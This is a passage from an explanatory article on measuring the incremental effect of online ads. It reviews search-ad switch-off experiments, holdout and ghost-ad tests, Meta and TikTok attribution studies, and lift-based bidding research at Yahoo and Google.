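Blake and colleagues explain that a shopper may go back and forth between Google and eBay several times in one sitting, so removing the ads can cut the number of clicks without cutting the number of shoppers. When they counted visits instead, a 1% drop in visits that began with an ad came with a 0.5% rise in visits from unpaid results and a 0.23% rise in direct visits to the site. These are percentages of different totals, and Blake and colleagues judge that most or all of the lost visits returned.

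A click can be incremental even when the sale is not, and Google's studies did not measure sales. Search Engine Land's *Even With A #1 Organic Ranking, Paid Ads Provide 50% Incremental Clicks* reports a follow-up that broke down results by the rank of the advertiser's own unpaid link. When that link ranked fifth or lower, 96% of ad clicks were incremental. When it ranked first, as it usually does on a search for the company's name, 50% were. That is still far above the 1.5% in eBay's first brand test, which suggests that eBay was an unusual advertiser.

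### Companies that fewer people know

Blake and colleagues say their results may not apply to small or new companies. Horton and Golden (2017), in *The Effects of Search Advertising on Competitors*, ran nearly the same experiment at a company they call Firm Vary, an online marketplace for services. The company spent about $10 million a year on search ads, but in a survey only 4.3% of Americans had heard of it, compared with 47% for LinkedIn. In March 2014, it switched off all its Google ads in half of the 210 market areas for four weeks. Horton and Golden had to discard one of those weeks because of a bidding problem and an attack on the company's website.

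New sign-ups fell by about 23% in the areas without ads. The study also compared this loss with the number of sign-ups credited to ads, a comparison that can't be made from eBay's paper. An estimated 63% of the credited sign-ups were incremental, with a 95% interval from 41% to 71%. At that rate, if a report shows a cost of $10 per credited sign-up, each incremental sign-up actually costs about $16.

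Firm Vary counted new customers, who also responded to search ads at eBay, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. An experiment on Firm Vary's existing customers' purchases might have found a much smaller effect.

The most direct challenge to eBay's brand-search result comes from Edmunds.com, a car information site with more than $200 million in annual revenue. *A Large-Scale Field Experiment to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising* (Coviello, Gneezy and Goette, 2017) found that the site lost more than half of its paid traffic when it stopped its brand ads. The researchers explain in VoxEU's *An experiment to estimate the effectiveness of branded search ads* that they monitored traffic in all 210 market areas from August to November 2015 and, after a baseline period, switched the ads off in a random 105. Unpaid clicks rose, but too little to replace the lost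 ad clicks. In areas where brand ads had supplied a large share of the traffic, about 72% of those clicks disappeared.

Edmunds measured visits, not revenue, so the objection to Google's studies applies here too. But a lost visit from someone who typed the company's name is harder to dismiss than a lost click from someone comparing guitars. The authors think the missing visitors probably went to rivals bidding on the word "Edmunds", though they did not observe this. They say they don't know why their result differs so much from eBay's.

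eBay and Edmunds are a real counterpart to the two invented shops with identical logs. At eBay, nearly all the people who had been clicking on brand ads arrived anyway. At Edmunds, fewer than half did.

### Rivals and the defence of a brand name

Companies often justify brand ads, which appear on searches for their own name, as a defence against competitors who may otherwise buy the top position. Blake and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies would be better off if neither bid on brand names, but each is tempted to take some of the other's traffic. Competitors did not take advantage when eBay stopped its brand ads, although some retailers kept bidding on phrases like "ebay shoes", as they had before.

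Horton and Golden could measure the effect on a rival because Firm Vary merged with its closest competitor during the experiment and the two companies pooled their data. Before the test, the competitor's ad usually appeared second on searches for Firm Vary's name. After Firm Vary's ad disappeared, the competitor's ad moved up to first, and its clicks did not increase. If it had captured every ad click Firm Vary lost on those searches, its own clicks there would have risen by about 10,000%, but the data rule out a rise of more than about 5%. The competitor's sign-ups did not measurably increase either.

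The authors infer that people who search for even an obscure company by name are trying to reach that company, and that it needn't pay to defend itself. The first inference fits the data well, but the second is less certain because the experiment stopped brand and non-brand ads together, so it could not show how many sign-ups Firm Vary lost from brand searches alone. The experiment also involved only one important rival.

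Larger experiments on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, found that rivals do take traffic. In *Competition and Crowd-Out for Brand Keywords*, Simonov, Nosko and Rao (2018) used data from thousands of brands. When no competitor advertised on a brand's name, the brand's own ad increased its traffic by only 1% to 4%, and by less for bigger brands. When competitors advertised and the brand did not, the competitors took 18% to 42% of the clicks. They took only 1% to 5% when the brand's ad was in first place above theirs. Simonov and his colleagues calculate that defensive ads pay well in such cases, and they describe eBay, a very strong brand without competing ads, as atypical. Rao and Simonov estimate that 11% of companies in eBay's position stopped buying brand ads after news of eBay's experiment.

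The 18% to 42% estimate comes from brands that had chosen not to advertise, which may differ from those that do. *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search* (Simonov and Hill, 2021) avoids this comparison by studying brands that normally held first place and measuring what happened when a competitor got it by chance. Bing creates these cases by shuffling the order of the ads and varying how many appear at the top on a small fraction of searches, for its own business purposes. Competitors in first place took 6% to 15% of the traffic, which is more than the 1% to 2% they took when the brand's ad was on top but well below the earlier estimate.

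Many of the clicks that competitors captured were also worth little. In a 2018 draft of the same study, about 43% of people who clicked on a competitor's ad in the top position returned to Bing within 30 seconds, compared with about 6% of those who clicked on the brand's own link. Some had probably clicked by mistake. A brand that loses 10% of its clicks to competitors this way will lose less than 10% of its sales.

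Defending against competitors' ads also costs more than it appears to. The draft puts the average price of a brand click at 23 cents, but the cost of each incremental click at 60 cents to $1.03, depending on how many competitors were advertising. Those prices imply that a fifth to two-fifths of the paid clicks were incremental. Whether 60 cents is a good price depends on what a visitor is worth to the company, but an auto-bidder that counts every credited sale in full will bid as though an incremental click cost 23 cents.

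The effect of a brand ad therefore depends on who else is bidding on the advertiser's name that week, which the advertiser can't control. This makes it risky to apply one company's result to another. According to ContentGrip's *Is branded search worth it?*, the headphone and speaker maker Bose paused its brand ads to test them.

### What a switch-off can show about the bidder

Software was already choosing eBay's bids. Blake and colleagues say that algorithms updated every day managed more than 100 million keywords and sent the bids automatically to the search engines. The experiment removed the ads but left the algorithms' objective unchanged. By comparing the ads the system bought with no ads, it measured the gap between the sales credited to the ads and the sales they caused. It cannot show what produced that gap, including whether the algorithms had learned to pursue credit for sales.

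A person who set one fixed bid for every keyword might have ended up with a similar gap, because frequent buyers search and click more, and eBay paid for each click. The paper also notes that advertisers could not yet target individuals online the way a company can mail a catalogue to a named customer. If a regular customer and a stranger both searched for "used gibson les paul", eBay's software had little ability to bid more for the regular. Much of the money could therefore have gone to regulars even if the system did not target them.

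The software may still have made matters worse. Keywords popular with regular customers would tend to show more credited sales per click, and software set to maximize credited sales would raise its bids on them. The paper doesn't report how the bids changed over time or what the algorithms were set to maximize, so it doesn't show whether this happened. Today's auto-bidders have more room to favour likely buyers because their signals include whether a person has visited the site before. This is a reason to test them, but it is not a finding from eBay.

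The experiments at Firm Vary and Edmunds also cannot test whether learning contributes to the gap, because they switched the ads off. If learning does contribute, the share of money spent on people who would buy anyway should grow as a bidder learns from credited sales and shrink when the same bidder gets a different objective. Both changes would happen while the ads are running.

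## Holdout tests compared with credited sales on social and display platforms

Social and display networks can run a holdout test during a live campaign, so an advertiser can compare the sales credited to the campaign with the sales it caused.

### How a platform withholds an ad

Conversion Lift is Meta's holdout test for advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) describes how it works. Meta randomly divides the advertiser's target audience into a test group and a control group, typically with about 90% in the test group. The ad competes in auctions for both groups. When it wins an auction for someone in the control group, Meta shows that person the runner-up ad instead. The control group therefore sees what it would have seen if the advertiser had run no campaign, including ads from rivals. Meta bears the cost, which is the difference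 between what it charges for the winning ad and for the runner-up.

Meta counts only people for whom the ad entered at least one auction. Even so, 23% of the test group in the median experiment never saw the ad, because other ads won or because they didn't scroll far enough. An analyst can't simply drop these people, because similar people in the control group would also have to be dropped, and the analyst can't identify them from an ordinary record of the ads shown.

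*Online Controlled Experiments for Personalised e-Commerce Strategies* (2018) describes a flawed test of retargeting, or advertising to people who have already visited the shop. The researchers compared customers who had received an ad with every control customer who had viewed a product. The control customers bought more, so the ads appeared to reduce sales. They fixed the test by showing charity ads to the control group and counting only those who received one.

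Software that optimises delivery can bias a test that shows charity ads to the control group, because it learns who responds to each ad. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) gives the example of the shoemaker Christian Louboutin and a charity that rescues sea turtles. The software shows the shoe ad to people who like fashion and the turtle ad to people who like nature, so comparing the two audiences mixes the effect of the shoe ad with their existing difference in taste.

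Johnson and colleagues propose ghost ads instead. When the advertiser's ad would have won an auction for someone in the control group, the platform records a ghost ad and shows the person whichever ad wins without it. Google uses a variant that simulates the auction for both groups, because a website can still reject an ad after the real auction. The analyst compares the people in each group who were predicted to get the ad, and corrects for the few in the treatment group who never received it.

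Even this method gives a clean comparison only up to the first ad. If an ad brings someone back to the shop, the delivery software may show her more ads, and if she buys, it may stop. Her counterpart in the control group doesn't trigger these changes. The researchers therefore use the first predicted ad to decide whom to compare and when to start counting, and ignore how many ads followed.

Meta compares everyone in the two groups and then divides the difference by the share of the test group that saw the ad. If 77% saw it and the test group made 0.77 more purchases per 1,000 people, the ad added one purchase for every 1,000 people who saw it.

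### Why the tests need so many people

Most people buy nothing from a given shop in a given week and a few spend a lot, so a small change in average spending is hard to detect. Randall Lewis and Justin Rao (2015), cited by Johnson and colleagues, concluded that an informative experiment can require more than ten million person-weeks (a person-week is one person observed for one week).

In Johnson and colleagues' own experiment, the standard deviation of the online retailer's sales per person was about ten times the average, which was typical of the retailers Lewis and Rao studied. With that much variation, an experiment needs about 640,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% increase in sales at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 1% increase requires 25 times as many, or 16 million per group.

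These figures assume that everyone in the test group sees the ad. If only one person in ten does, a 5% effect on those people becomes 0.5% across the whole group, and the test needs 64 million people per group. Ghost ads reduce this to 6.4 million, because the analyst can pick out the 640,000 in each group who saw the ad or would have seen it. This assumes that people who see the ad would otherwise buy as much as people who don't. In the retailer's experiment, comparing the whole groups would have required roughly 6 to 16 times as many people for the same precision.

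Advertisers also hesitate to run holdout tests because holding people out of a profitable campaign can lose sales. Showing those people charity ads instead adds to the expense, since someone has to pay for the space. According to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019), ghost ads have cut the cost of experiments at Google to about a tenth.

### Credited and incremental new users at TikTok

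The newest comparison comes from TikTok, which buys ads to attract new users to its own app. *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, published by TikTok employees in June 2026, compares credited new users with the results of 18 rounds of experiments in up to eight markets. It gives figures for eight of the comparisons, covering two markets, two advertising channels and two rounds. In those eight, the number of new users credited to the ads exceeded the number the ads brought in by 179% to 334%, so only 23% to 36% of the credit was incremental.

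The paper presents these eight results as representative and omits the rest as confidential. It also doesn't name the channels, so outsiders can't tell whether the ads appeared on searches for TikTok's name, where a large gap would be less surprising. A large gap makes the paper's correction method look more useful, but TikTok has little to gain from exaggerating how much of its advertising was wasted.

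The correction model learns from the experiments to predict how many incremental new users each channel brings in each day. In checks against later experiments, its eight published errors were all 10% or less. An alternative model used more detailed data but no experiments, estimating from individual devices or records who would have joined anyway. Its estimates ranged from 75% too low to 58% too high.

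TikTok's teams then moved budgets in line with the corrected figures, and the non-incremental share of credited users fell by about 15 percentage points. If it had started at 70%, for example, the incremental users in every 100 credited would have risen from 30 to 45. But this before-and-after comparison had no control group, so a change of season or smaller budgets could explain part of the fall. The paper also doesn't specify whether the two measurements came from experiments or from its own model. The result supports using corrected figures to set budgets, but people moved the money, so it doesn't show how an auto-bidder would behave if it received those figures.

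### Bad estimates and mostly good decisions

The gap between credited and incremental conversions was much smaller at Meta. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2026) analyses 2,226 results from 998 experiments, most of which measured several outcomes, such as page views and purchases. It compares incremental conversions per dollar with last-click conversions per dollar, which include conversions up to seven days after a click. Last-click credit was too high by a third on average, so about three-quarters of the credited conversions were incremental.

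Last-click credit was a poor estimate of an individual campaign's incremental conversions. Its R² was 0.19, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average for every campaign. The PIE model, which predicts incremental conversions from a campaign's settings and results, had an R² of 0.88 on campaigns it had not trained on.

Last-click credit would have led advertisers to a different decision from the experiment in 12% to 20% of campaigns, compared with 8% to 12% for the PIE model. These figures assume that an advertiser considers a campaign a success if its incremental conversions per dollar exceed a threshold, which was varied from half to one and a half times the median for similar campaigns.

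An estimate can be poor and still usually lead to the right decision. In an invented example, an advertiser wants at least 5 incremental sales per $1,000 spent.

| Campaign | Incremental sales per $1,000 | Credited sales per $1,000 | Right decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | Yes |
| B | 4 | 6 | No |
| C | 8 | 12 | Yes |
| D | 12 | 18 | Yes |
| E | 20 | 30 | Yes |

Credited sales are 50% too high in every campaign, which gives them an R² of only 0.29. But they rank the campaigns correctly. Only campaign B is close enough to the threshold for the error to change the decision, so the advertiser makes one wrong decision in five.

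Meta's data show the same pattern. The rank correlation between credited and incremental conversions per dollar, which would be 1 if campaigns ranked in the same order on both, was 0.89. The R² also gives more weight to expensive campaigns, while the share of wrong decisions counts all campaigns equally.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. With the threshold at the median, approving every campaign would be wrong only half the time, so the 19% error rate for purchases and similar outcomes is still substantial. Most of the errors also come from last-click credit making failed campaigns look successful. The high rank correlation covers a mix of outcomes, and a dollar buys more page views than purchases by either measure, which alone would produce some agreement. In separate analyses of early, middle and final steps towards a purchase, the R² of last-click credit fell below zero.

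The error also varied by industry. Credited conversions exceeded incremental ones by about 20% in e-commerce, 50% in retail and 100% in travel. An advertiser that used the overall average error to correct a travel campaign's credited conversions would still overestimate the campaign's effect.

For an auto-bidder, ranking people within a campaign matters more than ranking campaigns. Credited sales could be higher for the better of two campaigns even if the bidder spent too much in both on people who would have bought anyway. Gordon and colleagues used totals for each campaign, so their results don't show how well credit ranks the people within one.

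The paper offers a reason why last-click credit was fairly informative at Meta. People open Facebook to browse, so someone who stops scrolling, clicks an ad and buys within a week was probably influenced by the ad. Someone who searches for a product already wants it, so the paper warns against applying its results to search ads.

Last-click credit also leaves out people who saw an ad and bought later without clicking. These missing sales can offset credit for sales that would have happened anyway, so the three-quarters figure is a net result. The ads may have persuaded fewer than three-quarters of the credited buyers.

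The PIE model relies heavily on last-click credit. Adding it to the model's other inputs raised the R² from 0.46 to 0.85, so credit is much more useful when experiments are used to interpret it. This interpretation requires many experiments, since a model trained on 50 results had an R² of only 0.37. It may also go out of date. For campaigns in 2020, a model trained on 2019 campaigns had an R² of 0.60, compared with 0.81 for one trained on other 2020 campaigns. Meta's incremental attribution setting uses a similar approach.

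### Statistical adjustment without a control group

An advertiser without a control group might compare people who saw its ad with similar people who didn't. *Close Enough?* tests this method on 663 Meta experiments that began between November 2019 and March 2020. It sets the control groups aside, makes this comparison within each test group, and checks the estimates against the experimental results.

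The data included more than 5,000 pieces of information about each person, such as age, interests, recent activity, past conversions with the advertiser and Meta's own prediction of whether the person would convert. One method, matching, compared people with a similar predicted chance of seeing the ad. The other, double machine learning, also predicted who would convert and combined the two predictions to correct the comparison.

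The table gives the median relative lift, which is lift as a percentage of the baseline rate. A relative lift of 5% means that 105 people convert for every 100 who would have converted without the ad.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

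Double machine learning estimates differed significantly from the experimental results in about three-quarters of cases. Both methods usually improved on a simple comparison of people who saw the ad and people who didn't, but not enough to make the estimates reliable.

Gordon, Zettelmeyer and two co-authors had already found large discrepancies in a 2019 study of 15 Facebook experiments. The newer study used a more modern method and far more information about each person, and the discrepancies remained. It is not independent of the PIE paper, however, because that paper's data include all the same experiments.

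Two kinds of selection make the adjustment difficult. Lewis and Wong pointed out that people who spend more time online both see more ads and buy more. Meta's delivery system then selects among these people by ranking ads on the advertiser's bid, the predicted probability that the person will take the action the advertiser wants, and the ad's quality. The system updates its predictions during the campaign, but the researchers had only the prediction from each person's first auction. They blame the missing data more than the methods. Full adjustment would require a record of every auction, which ad platforms typically don't keep.

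Of the experiments' 1,673 results, 1,160 showed a statistically significant increase in conversions. But at the median relative lift of 5%, about 100 of every 105 people who bought after seeing an ad would have bought anyway. A rule that credits ads with every purchase after a view would count all of those purchases. Click-based credit can be much more accurate because it ignores most of them.

### Ads to people who have already visited the shop

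Retargeting may get credit for sales it didn't cause, since someone who leaves boots in a shopping cart may well come back without a reminder. In *Close Enough?*, the adjusted estimates were less accurate for campaigns aimed mainly at earlier visitors than for campaigns aimed at new customers. The paper suggests that retargeting may add further selection that the adjustment methods can't remove.

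Retargeting can still increase sales. Johnson and colleagues tested a two-week campaign for an online sports and outdoor retailer in the winter of 2014. The ads went to people who, in the previous 30 days, had viewed a product page or left a product in a cart or on a wish list. Google's delivery system optimised the campaign for purchases by people who clicked the ad, which are a form of credited sales.

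The simulation predicted that 566,377 people would see an ad, and Google withheld the ads from a random 30% of them. Among the rest, the ads increased purchases by 12.0% and revenue by 10.8%. This came to about $110,000 in extra revenue on a budget of $30,500, or $3.60 per dollar spent, with a 95% interval of about $1.60 to $5.60. At $3.60, the campaign would pay for itself if the retailer's profit before advertising was at least 28% of revenue.

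The system pursued credited sales among people already interested in the shop, and it also caused a substantial number of new sales. This is consistent with the idea that interested people may also be easier to persuade. It doesn't show that the system chose the best people to advertise to, because the experiment compared its choices only with showing no ads. About nine in ten of the purchases made after an ad would have happened without it, so crediting every purchase after a view would have overstated the effect roughly ninefold.

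This result comes from a single retailer, which was also Google's main partner in developing the test. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) reports a somewhat smaller effect, a median relative lift of 8% in conversions across 432 experiments on Google's display network.

### Who runs the tests and what they leave out

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell ads. Moakler works at Meta. Gordon and Zettelmeyer used to work there part-time and now hold positions at Amazon, which uses a version of PIE. Nubbemeyer worked at Google. The Meta studies' main findings are unflattering to ordinary ad reports but favour experiments, which Meta offers. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis. In November 2020, Facebook disclosed an error that had given advertisers incorrect results from its experiments for about a year. Gordon and his co-authors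 say it did not affect their data, which they took from an earlier stage of the process.

The advertisers are not typical either. They had chosen to run experiments, and the Meta studies include only US campaigns with at least one million people in the test group and at least 5,000 conversions. Among campaigns of the same size, those with more lift are more likely to meet the conversion minimum. A small shop's results could be quite different, and few small shops could run a test large enough to measure them.

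Timing can bias a test in either direction. The median Meta experiment lasted about a month, and a test misses sales that ads cause after the test has ended. A test may also count a sale that would have happened anyway if an ad only prompted someone to buy two weeks sooner. TikTok adjusts its results for conversions that ads bring forward.

Credit can also be too low. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* notes that measured lift can exceed the number of credited users if ads lead people to join through unpaid routes or if the tracking misses some ads. Holdout tests can also understate an ad's effect. Johnson and colleagues identified people by browser cookies, so when someone saw an ad on one device and bought on another, the sale could not count towards the ad's effect. They therefore consider their lift estimates lower bounds. Meta has less of this problem because its users log in.

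Shekhar and Howard (2026) show in *Privacy-Robust Incrementality Measurement for Advertising Systems under Signal Loss* that privacy rules can make even a large randomised test inconclusive. Suppose a platform records 1,050 sales in the ad group and 1,000 in a control group of equal size, but may have missed up to 5% of the sales in each group. The control group could have made as many as 1,053 purchases, so the ads may have had no effect. Shekhar and Howard simulated such losses in two public datasets from randomised experiments. Both original datasets showed a positive effect, but with sampling error and reporting noise included, they could not confirm one in any of their scenarios. They assumed these losses, so the result is a warning about small effects, not an estimate of how often real tests fail.

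### Separating people's intent from the system's choices

Like the experiments that switched search ads off, a holdout test can measure how many of the credited sales would have happened anyway, but not how much of that overcounting resulted from the automated bidder's choices.

Suppose 10% of likely buyers and 1% of other people would buy without seeing an ad, and the ad raises both rates by half a percentage point. The advertiser credits the ad with every purchase made after seeing it. The table compares two ways of showing the ad to 1,000 people.

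| Who sees the ad | Credited sales | Would have happened anyway | Incremental sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 likely buyers and 500 others | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| 900 likely buyers and 100 others | 96 | 91 | 5 |

A holdout test of the second campaign would correctly show that 91 of the 96 credited sales were not incremental. Only 36 of those 91 were credited because the delivery system showed more ads to likely buyers. The other 55 would have been credited even if it had divided the ads evenly.

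The TikTok and Meta comparisons resemble a test of the second campaign alone. The gap between credited and incremental sales reflects the combined effects of people's existing intent, the time they spend online, competition from other advertisers and the delivery system's predictions. Meta's system favours people who are predicted to convert, so its choices probably contribute to the gap, but these experiments can't measure by how much. Measuring that contribution requires randomly assigning people to different delivery rules and comparing the incremental sales under each.

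## Tests that change what the bidder is told to maximize

Changing what an auto-bidder maximises can show whether it reaches likely buyers because of its objective or only because they search and click more. If the pool of people, the ads and the auctions stay the same but the bidder reaches different people under a new objective, its earlier choices depended on the old one.

Xu and colleagues ran such a test on Yahoo's ad-buying platform, alongside their theorems about bidding on lift.

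### Three bidders at Yahoo

The researchers divided users at random into three equal groups and gave each group its own bidder. One always bid zero, so its group saw none of the advertiser's ads through Yahoo. Another bid in proportion to p, the probability that a person converts if the ad appears. The third bid in proportion to Δp, the lift. Five advertisers took part, each with its budget split equally between the two active bidders. Each campaign ran for one week, and the researchers counted conversions in all three groups for three weeks from its start. They could include uncredited conversions because code on the advertisers' sites and apps reported those too.

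Because Δp is usually much smaller than p, a lift bidder that multiplied Δp by the advertiser's usual payment would have lost almost every auction to rivals bidding on p. The researchers therefore multiplied that payment by the ratio of the average p to the average Δp. For example, if p averages 1%, lift averages 0.1% and the advertiser pays $100 per credited conversion, the lift bidder values an incremental conversion at $1,000. It then bids $1 for a person with average lift, the same amount the other bidder bids for a person with average p.

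Bidding on p produced 2.7% to 19.6% more conversions than showing no ads. Bidding on Δp produced 4.9% to 47.8% more.

| Advertiser | Conversions with no ads | Credited conversions, either bidder | Incremental conversions, bidding on p | Incremental conversions, bidding on Δp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 642 | 50 | 72 | 184 |
| 2 | 823 | 80 | 73 | 157 |
| 3 | 1,438 | 240 | 39 | 71 |
| 4 | 1,892 | 200 | 124 | 579 |
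| 5 | 5,610 | 500 | 1,098 | 2,681 |

The credited conversions match because the advertisers paid Yahoo for each one and both bidders used up equal budgets. An ordinary report would have shown no difference between the bidders, but the lift bidder brought in 1.8 to 4.7 times as many incremental conversions.

The paper gives no margins of error, but they can be roughly estimated from the conversion counts. If each conversion is an independent event, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about the square root of their combined conversions. For advertiser 1, the lift bidder's group had 826 conversions and the other bidder's had 714, a difference of 112 with a standard error of about 39, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Chance is even less likely to explain the differences for advertisers 4 and 5. Advertiser 2's difference is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual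 threshold for statistical significance, and advertiser 3's is only 0.6. If some customers bought several times, the true standard errors are larger.

The ratios are much less certain than the differences. For advertiser 4, bidding on p added 124 conversions, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 246. The lift bidder clearly added more conversions for this advertiser, but the estimate of 4.7 times as many could be far off.

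### What the equal credit concealed

Credited conversions sometimes understated the effect of the ads. Under bidding on p, advertisers 1 and 5 got more incremental conversions than credited ones. For advertiser 1 the gap is within the margin of error, but for advertiser 5 the ads added 1,098 conversions and Yahoo got credit for only 500. Credit overstated the effect for advertiser 3, which had 240 credited conversions and only 39 incremental ones.

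Last-touch credit may explain the shortfall. The advertisers were also running campaigns elsewhere, so someone persuaded by Yahoo's ad could have seen another company's ad before buying, and that company would have received the credit. The paper does not examine this possibility. Under bidding on Δp, credit fell below the incremental count for four of the five advertisers, which makes sense if the lift bidder put less weight on people about to buy and so showed the last ad less often.

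Credited sales can therefore be a poor score for a bidder even when they don't overstate the sales that ads caused. At Yahoo, 500 credited conversions could accompany either 1,098 or 2,681 incremental ones, and both results would get the same score.

The evidence that the audience changed is indirect, because the paper does not describe the people each bidder reached. The lift bidder paid 2.6% to 16.5% less per ad shown. Xu and colleagues infer that it avoided expensive auctions for people with a high p and bought ads for people who were easier to influence.

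The lift bidder also showed more ads, from 4% more for advertiser 3 to 46% more for advertiser 5. The extra ads could explain only part of the gain, since incremental conversions rose by at least 82% in every campaign. Unless the result was due to chance, as it may have been for advertiser 3, the lift bidder must also have found people more responsive to ads, or better moments to reach the same people.

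The two bidders may have differed in more than their objective. The lift bidder's model was trained on data from everyone, not only people who had seen ads, and the paper doesn't specify whether the other bidder's model was too. If it wasn't, some of the improvement could have come from better predictions.

With those reservations, the test is the best evidence so far that the objective itself directs money away from persuadable people. Yahoo's records of page views, searches, clicks and app use already contained the information needed to find them, but finding them was not part of the task given to the bidder using p.

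The comparison lacks a fourth group, in which a bidder uses neither p nor Δp and buys ads at random for the same money. That group would show whether pursuing credited conversions is worse than having no preference. Without it, the test shows only that bidding on p was worse than bidding on Δp. Xu and colleagues also did not track the bidders' choices over time, so a week of results cannot show whether the preference for likely buyers grows as the software learns.

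### Why Yahoo had a reason not to switch

Both bidders earned the same credit, so they brought Yahoo the same revenue, and anything extra Yahoo paid for ad space came out of its margin. The last two columns of the table show Yahoo's cost per incremental conversion.

| Advertiser | Media cost, bidding on p | Media cost, bidding on Δp | Cost per incremental conversion, p | Cost per incremental conversion, Δp |
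|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $279 | $300 | $3.87 | $1.63 |
| 2 | $1,065 | $1,468 | $14.59 | $9.35 |
| 3 | $25,522 | $25,838 | $654 | $364 |
| 4 | $10,847 | $11,183 | $87 | $19 |
| 5 | $19,297 | $23,502 | $18 | $9 |

The lift bidder's media cost was between 1.2% and 37.8% higher. Across the five campaigns, it spent about $5,300 more and produced about 2,270 more incremental conversions, at $2.33 each. That is cheap, but Yahoo would have paid the $5,300 and the advertisers would have received all the benefit.

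This is the conflict of interest that the theorems predict, and it appeared for every advertiser. It also makes the result a little more credible, because although Xu and colleagues had an interest in showing that their method worked, the method would have cost their employer money under its existing contracts.

### Bidders that create their own comparisons

Xu and colleagues estimated lift from existing records. Lewis and Wong propose a bidder that collects better evidence while it bids. It randomly withholds some bids and estimates the ads' effect using only the differences in exposure that this causes. This technique, called instrumental variables, works because whether a bid is randomly withheld doesn't depend on how likely the person was to buy.

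The model treats a person's chance of buying at each moment as a baseline plus the remaining effect of earlier ads. Suppose an ad will add $10 in sales, and half of its remaining effect is used up each day. It adds $5 on the first day, $2.50 on the second, and so on. The bidder bases its bid on the ad's total predicted effect over time, which excludes the baseline.

The timing of ads and purchases also matters in the training data. An advertiser may stop showing ads to a person who has just bought. If the records contain only daily totals, buyers will appear to have seen fewer ads than non-buyers, and a model trained on those totals could estimate that ads prevent purchases. Lewis and Wong avoid this error by modelling time continuously, so that the model uses the information the bidder had at the moment of each bid.

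When the bidder randomizes individual bids instead of users, each person gets some ads and misses others, which helps separate the kind of ad that works from the kind of person who responds. The comparison weakens if many auctions occur between an ad and a purchase, because the random bids then give everyone roughly the same amount of advertising. Withholding all ads from some users avoids that problem but makes the two groups' later bids hard to compare, as in the ghost-ad tests.

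This method produces noisy estimates because random withholding explains only a small part of why people see ads, and the method discards the rest of the variation. Lewis and Wong suggest using an ordinary predictive model wherever the evidence shows no conflict with the causal one. They also discuss training on a more frequent outcome, such as website visits, and converting visits into expected profit. Both options reduce noise but reintroduce some bias.

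Lewis and Wong treat bidding software as a black box "designed to maximize whatever metric we input". They suggest that advertisers who can't replace the software report to it, for each sale, only the share that the ads are estimated to have caused. This would redirect the software only if its choices follow the metric it is given, as the Yahoo test suggests they do.

TikTok uses a similar arrangement for its budgets. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* describes a correction layer that leaves the company's existing attribution system in place and passes adjusted counts to the tools for budget allocation and campaign evaluation. Non-incremental users declined afterward, but there was no control group, so this is weaker evidence than the Yahoo test.

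Lewis and Wong say their approach is "likely to secure a significant improvement" in the return on advertising, but this is a prediction, not a test result. Badanidiyuru, Feng and colleagues develop a version with a mathematical guarantee in *Incrementality Bidding via Reinforcement Learning under Mixed and Delayed Reward* (2022). In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Two of the paper's researchers worked at Google Research.

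The bidder meets each person in a series of auctions, typically about 50. The effect of an ad depends on its place in the series and on how many auctions have passed since that person last saw the advertiser's ad. A second ad right after the first may be nearly worthless, so winning one auction changes the value of the next one. Learning an ad's effect is hard because a sale may come late and several ads may have contributed to it. The software groups people who have seen ads at exactly the same points so far and compares those who get the next ad with those who don't.

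This method works only if some people don't see the next ad, so Badanidiyuru and colleagues assume that no permitted bid is certain to win. A bidder that wins nearly every brand search comes close to violating that assumption.

The software first explores without regard to expected profit. It bids high at chosen points in the series of auctions and zero at all others until it has enough examples of each combination of position and gap since the last ad. With 50 auctions per person, there are 1,275 combinations. After exploring, it bids as though each ad's effect were at the top of its plausible range, so it keeps trying ads whose effect is still uncertain.

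Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that the total loss from having to learn grows roughly with the square root of the number of people. With 100 times as many people, the limit on the average loss per person falls to about a tenth. A large campaign can therefore explore with little average loss per person, provided someone accepts the losses at the start.

The guarantee applies to a simplified model, and the paper contains no field test. The model treats everyone as alike, so it learns when another ad is worth buying but not which people to buy it for. It also assumes that, among people with the same history of ads, those who get the next ad were no more likely to buy without it than those who miss it. Real competitors bid more for likely buyers, so a lost auction may be a sign that the person was about to buy. Random withholding, as in Lewis and Wong's design, deals with this problem directly.

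### Meta's incremental attribution setting

In 2025, Meta began offering advertisers on Facebook and Instagram a different objective for ad delivery, called incremental attribution. Standard attribution, which remains available, credits conversions within set periods after a click or view, while incremental attribution has no such periods. Meta describes the new setting as machine learning models that "predict whether a conversion is caused by an ad", according to Jon Loomer Digital (2025), a training business for advertisers. According to Meta's documentation, as quoted by Social Media Today, the chosen attribution model "informs ad delivery" and also determines how conversions are credited. The setting therefore changes both the advertiser's report and who sees the ads.

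*Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data* reports that the setting, at first limited to selected advertisers, became available worldwide. Fred Leach, a vice president at Meta, told AdExchanger that the setting doesn't need a control group, as a lift test does, because Meta trained the system on data from thousands of past campaigns. An advertiser that turns it on therefore gets a prediction based on other campaigns rather than a measurement of its own campaign.

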